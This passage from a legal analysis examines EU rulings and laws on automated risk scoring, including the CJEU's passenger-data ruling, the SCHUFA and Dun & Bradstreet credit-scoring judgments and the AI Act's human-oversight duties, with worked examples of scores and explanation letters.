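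### What the passenger, the court and the inspectors must be able to understand

Under paragraph 210, a passenger who is considering legal action must be able to understand how the system works, though not necessarily see its criteria. The same applies to the criteria that guided the human review, so the passenger is also entitled to some idea of how officials are supposed to check the hits the system produces.

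Read literally, the paragraph requires a general explanation. Authorities could write to Maria that software compared the route, timing and payment of her booking with patterns from earlier investigations, and that an official then looked for further signs of an offence. They would not have to mention cash. Kuşkonmaz interprets the duty more strictly, writing that authorities must explain how the analysis led to a particular decision about the person.

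The precedent the Court cited supports her. *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by Evelien Brouwer, describes that earlier case, in which a member state refused short-term visas because another state had objected. Applicants in such cases generally learn neither the content of the objection nor which state raised it. Brouwer compares this to a black box, although no algorithm was involved. The Court held in 2020 that an applicant must be able to find out the reasons for the decision, either from the decision itself or on request. If the same standard applies to passengers, a general description of the system would not be enough.

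Brouwer is still uneasy about the compromise. A passenger whom an airline has refused to let on board has to estimate her chances in court, and she can hardly judge whether the criteria are discriminatory without seeing them. Passengers also can't ask for reasons if they don't know that a computer picked them out. Thönnes and Vavoula conclude that authorities must notify people of verified matches, though neither the directive nor most national laws expressly provide for this.

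Once the case is in court, the judge may examine the whole file, including the criteria, under paragraph 211. The passenger may do so too, unless State security is at risk. For this point the Court relied on an earlier judgment about an EU citizen excluded by a member state on security grounds. Brouwer recalls that the state must prove that disclosure would harm its security, and that an independent authority must be able to check this. Under paragraph 212, the unit's data protection officer must also have access to the criteria and databases, and the supervisory authority may inspect them.

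### Does the ruling ban all machine learning?

Most of the disagreement about the ruling arises because the Court's two arguments don't cover the same systems. The argument based on the word "pre-determined" counts against a system that changes itself, even if it is easy to understand. The opacity argument applies to any system that nobody understands, including one that never changes.

On the broadest interpretation, units may not use machine learning at all. The judgment puts "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as though the terms meant the same, and describes opacity as a feature of artificial intelligence in general. Kuşkonmaz comes close to this view, contrasting rules that people have coded with systems that train themselves on unlabelled data and draw their own conclusions from the patterns. Her description doesn't quite fit the training that Gerards describes,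 in which developers tell the model which past passengers were terrorists, so even her account leaves some doubt about whether units may use ordinary trained models.

The broad interpretation would also exclude systems to which neither of the Court's arguments applies. A learning program can go through ten thousand old cases and produce the three-line points table from Maria's example, which an official can then read, approve and leave unchanged for a year. The Court's words about modification without human review would also be superfluous if it had wanted to exclude every trained model.

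On the narrowest interpretation, units may use any model that doesn't change itself in operation. This fits the word "pre-determined" well, since a frozen model is fixed before the flight. But it also makes the ruling easy to avoid, because a unit could train a neural network on past bookings, switch off the learning and use it, despite the opacity that worried the Court. It could also retrain the network regularly with a committee's approval, the same loophole that the French decision left.

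Thönnes rejects the claim that the Court banned self-learning algorithms altogether. He reads the prohibition as covering algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement "and/or" are too opaque for an effective remedy. A frozen neural network, which is opaque but doesn't change itself, would therefore be lawful if both conditions are required but prohibited if either is enough. Thönnes foresees two ways around the prohibition: software that one day gives satisfactory reasons for its results, and training methods that involve people at intervals, so that the system never learns entirely on its own.

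On the day of the ruling, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, announced in *Court ruling on passenger data* that authorities could not use "black box" machine learning to assign risk values. On this reading, the test is whether someone can trace how a hit came about. Gerards, more hesitantly, infers that machine learning can help to set criteria only under very strict conditions, and that the Court prefers people to set the criteria, or at least to apply or check them. Thönnes and Vavoula leave the exact scope of the ban open, but are sure that the Court insists on meaningful human intervention.

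Applying each interpretation to Maria's possible hits makes the differences clearer. The table compares four versions of the trained model, which vary in whether people can read them and whether they change themselves.

| Source of Maria's hit | If all machine learning is excluded | If only self-changing systems are excluded | If only untraceable hits are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpol database | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
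| Written rule on route, late booking and cash | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Fixed points table with learned weights | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Fixed neural network | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Points table that changes its weights every night | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful, if the unit keeps each version |
| Neural network that keeps learning | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Everyone agrees on how the ruling applies to a database, a written rule and a neural network that keeps learning. A points table that updates itself every night is also a fairly easy case. Its hits may be perfectly traceable, but the Court expressly mentioned changes in weights, so traceability cannot be the only legal test.

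The remaining case is the fixed neural network, which is the system an authority is most likely to want. Paragraph 194 does not clearly exclude it, and a government could argue that "such technology" in paragraph 195 refers only to the self-learning systems described before it. But the government would then have to explain how its reviewers verify that the network does not discriminate, as paragraph 206 requires, and what the judge should examine under paragraph 211. If it can't, the network breaches the ruling anyway. The most convincing interpretation is therefore that a screening system must not change itself and, as a separate condition, that people must be able to trace each hit to its reasons. The narrower view, that the ruling excludes only self-learning systems, is still arguable because the Court never stated both conditions together.

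Traceability is a matter of degree. A unit might explain a hit with an engineer's estimate of which inputs raised the network's score, and the Court set no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be. If the estimate is wrong, the reviewer will look for exonerating facts about the wrong inputs.

A unit might also use machine learning only to find patterns in stored bookings, and officials might then turn those patterns into written rules. Suppose a program finds a correlation between serious crime and aisle seats booked on Tuesdays, and an official makes this a rule. A reviewer would then know exactly why the software flagged a passenger, but not why aisle seats booked on Tuesdays should matter.

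The Court's remarks on criteria are more useful here than its remarks on artificial intelligence. Under paragraph 198, criteria must target people whom one might reasonably suspect, and paragraph 199 refers to conduct that suggests an offence according to the authorities' findings and experience. A bare correlation between smuggling and Tuesday travel would fit these descriptions badly. An investigator would have a much better case if they could explain the correlation, perhaps because a smuggling ring's contact worked only on Tuesdays. To review a hit properly, the reviewer may therefore need to know both which rule produced it and the reason for that rule.

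Gerards values the duties on documentation and access by courts and supervisors more than the Court's trust in human intervention. She suggests that the Court should also have required safeguards against discrimination in the programming and training. This suggestion has some merit, because a developer with the training data can test for a biased pattern before the system flags anyone.

### Belgium and the other member states since 2022

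The case returned to the Belgian Constitutional Court, which decided it on 12 October 2023. In *Judgment 131/2023* (2023), the court annulled part of the passenger-data law and upheld the rest, provided that the authorities interpret it in a certain way. *Suivi des décisions préjudicielles* (2024), a survey by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, notes that the Belgian court relied on the Court of Justice's ruling in annulling several provisions.

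The Belgian judges partly followed the CJEU's method, upholding provisions subject to conditions. This approach respects parliament but leaves the wording of the provisions unchanged, so a new employee at the Passenger Information Unit will learn of the conditions only if someone has included them in her instructions. The CJEU requires clear and precise rules to guide reviewers, which suggests that states should write these conditions down.

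Few governments seem to have acted quickly on the ruling. De Capitani (2023) complained in *Passenger name record (PNR) data* that it should have led to a review of national laws but had not. Governments did, however, discuss the limits on flights within the EU, which affect far more data. French officials thought that units could collect all the bookings and process only those for selected flights, while German officials believed that collecting them all would already violate the ruling.

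Progress on the criteria is harder to judge from outside. Kuşkonmaz reports that member states are sceptical about sharing their risk assessments, for administrative and national security reasons. Without some exchange, a unit can't easily learn that a unit in another country has dropped a rule because it kept flagging innocent people. The ban on self-learning systems has not ended searches for unknown suspects. Germany, for example, uses dozens of criteria to look for them.

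### ETIAS and visa applications

Other EU systems raise the same problem before a traveller buys a ticket. One is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for travellers who don't need a visa. If Maria were Brazilian, she would fill in an online form before her trip, and software would compare her answers with databases and with "specific risk indicators", which combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. The indicators are meant to identify security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. When an applicant matches an indicator, a national unit has to assess the match individually and may not refuse the application automatically.

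ETIAS is so similar in structure to passenger screening that the ruling very likely affects it too, though some of the Court's arguments transfer better than others. The argument from the word "pre-determined" is specific to the PNR Directive, so a lawyer would have to make it again from the wording of the ETIAS Regulation, under which officials establish the indicators in advance. The argument from Article 47 of the Charter is more general, because the right to an effective remedy applies whenever national authorities implement EU law. The argument about reviewers also transfers, because in both systems an official can't usefully assess a hit without being able to find out what caused it.

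Thönnes and Vavoula expect the ruling to guide the assessment of other instruments that search large amounts of data for threats, though they accept that some of its standards are specific to passenger data. The requirement of reasonable suspicion is probably one of these. It makes sense for judging whether someone may be a terrorist or a serious criminal. But an official who assesses the risk that a tourist will overstay is predicting something that is often not a crime, so the Court's threshold is of little use to her.

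Discrimination may be an even bigger problem in ETIAS. Brouwer notes that the ETIAS Regulation, like the PNR Directive, forbids indicators based on characteristics such as race, ethnicity or religion, but that other data can reveal these characteristics. The Court encouraged units to concentrate on conduct, and a booking shows how someone travels. An ETIAS form contains much less information about conduct. It mostly shows who someone is and where she lives, and the combination of a city, a nationality and an occupation can come close to describing an ethnic group.

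Visas are somewhat different, because an official decides every application on a fairly thick file, with bank statements, an employer's letter and sometimes an interview. The official can often judge the applicant without knowing why the software produced a high risk score. The danger is that the score determines how sceptically the official reads the file, as it did with the British streaming tool. According to Brouwer, the Dutch data protection authority has questioned whether the foreign ministry's profiling for short-term visas is proportionate and whether it discriminates. An official who knew that a warning rested mainly on nationality and age could give it less weight, but one who sees only "high risk" may assume that the warning is based on something specific to the applicant.

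Visa applicants have a legal advantage over air passengers because the Court took its standard on reasons from a visa case, so they don't have to argue by analogy that they may learn why a consulate refused them. They may have a second advantage under data protection law. Kuşkonmaz points out that the GDPR, rather than the Law Enforcement Directive, would have governed the units' work if its purpose had been to improve border controls. Authorities that screen people for immigration purposes can therefore fall under the GDPR's duty to provide information about the logic involved, which has no counterpart in the articles on police data. How much this duty helps applicants depends on whether the screening counts as a solely automated decision even though an official signs the refusal.

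In October 2024, the Ligue des droits humains asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law that set up Belgium's national ETIAS unit (Belgian Constitutional Court, 2025).

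## 2023 to 2025: credit scores as decisions and the explanation owed to the person

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The bank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. If the score is read as a probability of repayment, about 14 in every 100 comparable borrowers would fail to pay.

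Her case led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, on who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as they did. The woman, whom the Court calls OQ, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted this. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

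### How a score becomes a decision

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score can meet all three conditions of Article 22(1) GDPR: a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was automatic. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. They concluded that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

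The Court therefore examined whether the agency's scoring was automated and what consequences followed at the bank. A bank employee who signs the refusal doesn't make the process any less automated. Her involvement only helps show how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The judges supported this reading by reasoning that if the score merely prepared the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. OQ could then not use Article 15(1)(h) to demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but even if its refusal fell under Article 22, the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The scoring would also fall outside the prohibition in Article 22, and any two companies could avoid the rule by dividing the work between them.

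This argument for protecting OQ is convincing, but the Court could perhaps have closed the gap by requiring the bank to obtain the reasons for a score before relying on it. That would have informed the bank's employee as well as the customer. The Court instead placed the duty on the agency, which left the employee no better informed than before.

The ruling also strengthened the right to human review. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the three safeguards, including human intervention, that Article 22(3) guarantees only for decisions necessary for a contract or based on consent. Germany's provision on scoring regulated the use of scores but not their production, so it was doubtful whether it qualified as such a law, and the Court left that question to the Wiesbaden judges.

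### The employee who cannot examine the score

A bank employee who sees only "85.96%, high risk" has little reason to depart from it. She may notice that OQ has always paid her debts, but she can't tell whether the score already reflects this. If she and her colleagues follow low scores because they have no better basis for deciding, the bank draws strongly on them, and SCHUFA's calculation becomes a decision under Article 22. Withholding the explanation for a score from reviewers therefore makes their review more likely to be legally irrelevant.

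However, the Court's test is how strongly the lender draws on the score, whether or not its staff understand it. A statistician who knows every weight in the model and refuses every applicant with a low score draws on it as strongly as a clerk who does the same without knowing any of the weights. A clerk who bases her decisions mainly on payslips and existing debts might not draw on it strongly, even if she doesn't understand the score. The SCHUFA ruling gives a bank a reason to rely less on scores it can't examine, but it doesn't oblige the bank to find out what is in them.

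It also raises the question of who should carry out the human intervention. Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide it, and for the score the controller is presumably the agency. An agency employee can check the calculation for mistakes but can't grant the loan, so OQ might need someone at SCHUFA to correct the score and someone at TeamBank to reconsider the refusal.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

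The most common complaint about the ruling is that its threshold is unclear. Hoffmann, in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, welcomes the closing of the gap but notes that the Court did not say when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

Showing that a bank's refusals depend on credit scores is partly a statistical problem. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and few others, the dependence is fairly obvious. If it refuses 70 of every 100 applicants with low scores and 40 of every 100 with good ones, the difference may come from the scores. It may also come from income, because people with low scores often earn less and the bank might have refused them anyway. Separating the two would require giving the bank's staff the same files with different scores attached, which no rejected customer can do.

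Courts have since filled the gap with differing rules about evidence. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court found that SCHUFA's score was clearly a determining criterion, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The court inferred this from the commercial use of the score and from banks' letters, and accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. The Bayreuth Regional Court went further in April in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for a score, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced the company's decision unless the other side disproves it. This helps consumers, although paying for information shows only that a company uses it, not that the company always follows it.

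The higher courts have been stricter. In July 2025, Munich's Higher Regional Court (OLG München) found no basis for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant shows that a decision rested on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score beruhenden Entscheidung*, 2025).

Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and companies of this kind could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The lower court thought it was enough that the score played a decisive part in such procedures. The supreme court set that judgment aside because nobody had established that a specific decision had been made about the man or how it had affected him. Under the ruling, the mere possibility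 of harm does not entitle a person to information about the logic involved.

This is a sensible reading of Article 22, which requires an actual decision. But it may exclude the people who know least about what was decided. A web shop that offers a customer only payment in advance may not tell him that it has refused him anything, so he may not be able to name the decision he wants explained. In the Uber case, the Dutch judges expected the company to prove that its human review was real, which seems fairer when only the company can see what happened.

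### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA ruling settled who owes the explanation but not what it must contain. The Court answered that second question in a case about CK, an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed a trade secret and went to court, where it lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. Their judgment became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for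 enforcing the judgment, decided the agency had already done enough.

CK then turned to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency still had to give her. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

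There was good reason to check the agency's explanation. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Either the agency had sent the phone company a different profile or its explanation to CK did not describe what had happened.

### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The agency must give the explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

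The Court began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared the translations. In French, Dutch and Portuguese, the information has to be useful, and in Romanian it has to be relevant. The Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance, while the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version has "procedure" and the Polish has "principles", and the Court used both words in its ruling.

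The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the information than to dictionary meanings. It reasoned that the rights to express a view and contest a decision cannot fully protect someone who doesn't first understand the reasons for that decision. It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This contradicts the main conclusion Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi reached in 2017. They were right that recital 71 is not binding, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding.

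Sending someone a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. With help, CK could have recalculated her score from the expert's list and still not have known why the agency considered her a risk. The agency must describe the process so that she can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", words that are missing from this passage in the provisional English text of the judgment. The addition fits the rest of the ruling, since a list of data alone would not explain the principles applied.

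For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It left this to the Vienna court, so counterfactual explanations are an option rather than a general requirement.

The words "actually applied" addressed the contradictory information CK had received. If the agency had withheld the profile it made for the phone company, she was entitled to see it. The agency also had to explain why the result of the real profiling differed from the one it had given her, and a plausible account of how scores usually work was not enough.

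The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions, though it did not prohibit opaque models. A company that uses a neural network for such decisions and cannot find out why the network rejected a customer cannot perform this duty. Its only safe options are to change the model or stop relying on it alone. It remains uncertain whether an engineer's estimate of the reasons, produced by a second program, describes the principles "actually applied".

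### An example with numbers

Jonas, an invented customer, wants a phone contract. A credit agency starts everyone at 400 points and adds or subtracts points for five factors. The phone company automatically refuses customers with fewer than 550.

| Factor | Jonas's data | His points | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | No unpaid debts | 110 | 110 |
| Time at current address | Five months | 10 | 60 |
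| Credit enquiries in the past year | Seven | −45 | 0 |
| Age of bank account | One year | 20 | 50 |
| Neighbourhood | Below-average repayment | 15 | 40 |

His score is 400 + 110 + 10 − 45 + 20 + 15 = 510, so he is 40 points short. When he asks why, the agency could reply:

> We assessed your creditworthiness with a recognised statistical method. It uses your payment record, address, credit enquiries and bank account, and compares you with people who have similar characteristics. Your score is 510. We cannot disclose the weighting of the factors because it is a business secret.

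This reply would fail. It names types of data without telling Jonas which of them hurt him, and it would be equally true of a customer with 650 points. It also leaves out the neighbourhood, or hides it behind the word "address". A better letter might be:

> Your score was 510, and the phone company refuses customers below 550. Your score was low mainly because you have lived at your address for only five months and seven companies made enquiries about your credit in the past year. In our records, people who often move or apply for credit have missed more payments. Your new bank account and repayment rates in your neighbourhood also lowered your score, but less. Your payment record is clean and counted fully in your favour. You would have scored 555 with no more than two enquiries, or 560 with two years at your address, and either score would have been enough. We enclose a list of the enquiries.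 If it is wrong or gives a false picture, you can write to us and an employee will look at your case.

This explanation would probably pass, provided it is true. It isn't much longer, and it doesn't contain the full points table. Jonas sees from the list that six of the seven enquiries came from lenders he had asked for quotes on the same used car. If the agency counted them as one, he would have two enquiries and 555 points.

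The example also shows why counterfactuals alone can mislead. Living in the best neighbourhood would have raised Jonas's score only to 535, which was not enough to get him the contract. A letter that listed only the changes that would have got him the contract would therefore omit his neighbourhood, even though it may be the factor he most wants to challenge.

With only five factors, the points table is nearly an explanation in itself. SCHUFA's older scores are harder to explain this way because they drew on more than 250 possible factors, according to PPC Land.

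### Who may see the trade secret

A short letter is easier to understand than a formula but harder to verify. Jonas can't tell from it whether the agency really deducted 45 points for his enquiries. Companies have usually resisted deeper checks by claiming trade secrets, a defence that long had strong support in Germany. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice protected the score formula, the weights and the make-up of comparison groups under the data protection law then in force (Blasek, 2025).

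Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information in question to the supervisory authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see, but the result should not be a refusal to provide any information. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because a member state can't fix the outcome of the balancing in advance.

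This takes the choice away from the company, which previously could often write "business secret" and wait to see if the customer would sue. It also lets someone compare the simple letter with the real calculation. A judge may not be able to do this alone, as the Vienna court had needed an expert even to draw up its list. The procedure starts only when a company claims that something is protected. If it claims no secret and sends a plausible but inaccurate letter, the customer has to notice that something is wrong. CK could do so because her good score didn't match the refusal.

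### What Austrian and German courts have ordered

Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the credit agencies' trade body. The first important order followed on 28 May 2025, in a complaint separate from CK's. Austria's Federal Administrative Court had suspended that case the year before to wait for the Court of Justice's ruling (BVwG, 2024).

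The complainant had asked a credit agency about its data processing in 2018 and received a three-page reply. The agency denied making automated decisions and, at first, having any specific score for this person. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, only in court did it emerge that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" rating of 2, both meaning very good creditworthiness. The agency also claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, did not specify what was secret or submit it to the judges. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied and to state more precisely what it used the data for.

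This complainant might not win today. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has since required a specific decision with real effects on the person, and someone with a very good score may not have been refused anything. Meanwhile, the Austrian data protection authority has gone beyond requiring explanations. In September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy organisation noyb, it prohibited the agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

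OQ's own case ended, at least for the time being, on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many factors, alongside income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden court was not persuaded, because the bank requested the score for every application. SCHUFA had also built a special scorecard for this loan because its borrowers were riskier than ordinary bank customers, and a bank would be unlikely to order a custom score and then give it little weight.

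According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court required an explanation of OQ's own case, and abstract or general information was not enough. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, rank them by their influence on the score and explain why they predict repayment. It must also tell OQ whether data about her neighbourhood played a part, how changes in her data would have altered the result, and why 85.96% counts as a high risk. SCHUFA does not have to disclose the formula or the comparison groups, according to the same report.

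SCHUFA had weakened its own claim to secrecy in April 2025 by announcing a new score that consumers can calculate themselves from twelve criteria with published point values. The judges could not see why it needed to hide the reasons for an old score while promising to reveal everything about the new one. The announcement also suggests that a credit agency can work with a much simpler model, though SCHUFA will learn only from experience whether the twelve criteria predict defaults as well as the old factors did.

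The judgment requires the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA but leaves the choice of measure open, and the court permitted an appeal. Some people have also sought money, and the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. In *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, Kellner and Legath (2025) report a further reference to the Court of Justice on automated scoring in credit checks.

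### Does the reviewer have a right to the reasons too?

Article 15 gives rights to the person whose data a company processes, not to the employee who reviews the decision. The court did not mention in either ruling what that employee must be able to see. If reviewers are entitled to the reasons, that entitlement must come from the task Article 22(3) gives them.

A reviewer at the agency almost certainly needs an explanation of the score. A loan officer can set a score aside and decide afresh, but an agency employee doesn't grant loans. After SCHUFA, the score itself is the decision under review, so she can't judge whether it is right without knowing how the agency calculated it. When Jonas writes that six enquiries concerned the same car, she has to know that enquiries count, that each one beyond the second lowers the score, and that the correction would raise his score above 550. The CJEU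 held that a person needs the reasons for a decision to contest it effectively, so the employee who answers Jonas should presumably know at least as much about the decision as he does.

The letter to the customer may not tell a reviewer enough. The Court wanted it short and simple, but a reviewer might also need to know how often people who score 510 default, or how reliable the model is for someone who has just moved. The reviewer needs this information when the objection arrives, whereas a company can write its letters one at a time, weeks after the refusal.

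The bank's employee has a weaker claim to an explanation, although she is the one who might prevent a wrong refusal. The agency owes its explanation to the customer, and the two rulings don't oblige it to send the bank a copy. If she gives real weight to other evidence, the bank may no longer draw strongly on the score, and then even the customer loses this particular right to an explanation. The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, but it also belongs to the affected person. For now, the surest way for a bank employee to learn the reasons for a score may be through the rejected customer, who can request them from the agency and share them with her.

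## 2024 to 2026: the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive on what overseers must understand

A bank employee who sees only "85.96%, high risk" has no clear right under the GDPR to learn how the score was produced. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses this more directly by requiring companies that supply high-risk systems to make them understandable to the people who oversee their use, whether or not a customer complains. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027.

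The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has some duties, and the deployer, the bank or authority that uses it, has others. The European Commission reproduces the main provisions in *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that make it less reliable. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people.

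The bank employee could learn a lot from such instructions, for example how many borrowers with a score of 85.96% default, or that the score is unreliable for people who have just moved. But she wouldn't necessarily learn why this customer received that score. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but a provider whose model has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe.

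Accurate figures can also mislead. The hypothetical passenger software finds 90% of offenders, but nearly all its hits are false because offenders are so rare. To interpret a hit correctly, a reviewer also needs to know how rare offenders are, which the deployer may know better than the provider.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

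- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

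Maria's reviewer should therefore be able to notice if the software suddenly starts flagging everyone who booked through one travel agency, and should be free to clear Maria despite a score of 0.87. The duty concerning automation bias requires only that the reviewer can stay aware of the tendency. Whether awareness helps anyone resist it is an empirical question.

The Act doesn't forbid self-learning systems. Under Article 13, the instructions must list any changes to the system that the provider determined in advance at the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The Act is more permissive than the Court of Justice's 2022 rule for passenger screening, which still applies alongside it.

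### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera feed with a database to find out who people are. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match only once in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second officer simply follows the first one's decision, the rate stays at one in ten. Real pairs of officers probably fall in between, because a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person can fool both of them.

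The officers don't need to know which facial features the software measured, because they can compare the two pictures themselves, much as a radiologist can examine a scan. Two people looking at Maria's score would have nothing comparable to examine, so a second signature would add little. Uber's risk team also needed two members to agree before it deactivated a driver, but this didn't convince the judges in Amsterdam that the review was real.

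The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities have the most obvious use for such systems in these fields, so the rule's practical value depends heavily on how many states use the exception.

### The deployer's staff

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The regulators' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 GDPR already mentioned authority and competence. Article 26 usefully adds training and support, but it doesn't mention time. In *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper lists time and independence among a reviewer's needs, and warns that a workflow can turn a recommendation into the default decision. This commonly happens when reviewers must give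 a longer justification for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing with it.

Deployers keep considerable freedom in organising their staff. The AI Act does not limit how many files an employee may review in a day, although if a bank gave a well-trained employee 200, a regulator could argue that she lacked the necessary support. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct a decision later.

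Deployers also have to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, even if it only assists an employee. This partly fills a gap in the GDPR, but people still won't learn how carefully the employee considered their file. The information rules of the Law Enforcement Directive apply to police systems and let states withhold much of this information.

The July 2026 amendment weakened a more general duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures that support this, because stricter obligations would burden smaller companies in particular, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 26 separately requires that overseers have the necessary training.

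### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, border control, and access to credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the list.

According to the Commission, putting a human in the process doesn't change a system's classification, which depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A provider therefore can't make a system low-risk by requiring somebody to approve its results. The Commission's reason, given in its discussion of lie detectors at borders, is that even an official who makes the final decision may rely too much on the machine. Under the GDPR, by contrast, genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22 and the duties that depend on it.

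Systems that do only minor tasks, such as a narrow procedural step or preparatory work, are exempt. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so practically every individual risk score falls outside it.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | A score that decides which travellers guards check more closely; individual risk flags on visa or travel authorisation applications | Forecasts of migration flows; software that only checks whether a visa application is complete |
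| Police | Profiling that picks out possible suspects; estimates of whether a detained person will reoffend | Maps of likely burglaries that profile nobody; number-plate readers |
| Credit | Scores and creditworthiness checks for individuals | Assessments of companies from their accounts; fraud detection |
| Welfare | Evaluating whether someone is eligible for an essential public benefit or service | Finding people who may need preventive care, without deciding their eligibility |

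The border category covers ETIAS-style flags on travel authorisations and tools that rank visa applicants by nationality, as the British streaming tool did. For the police, the Commission describes systems that use certain criteria to pick out potential suspects from the general population. This description fits passenger screening with a trained model.

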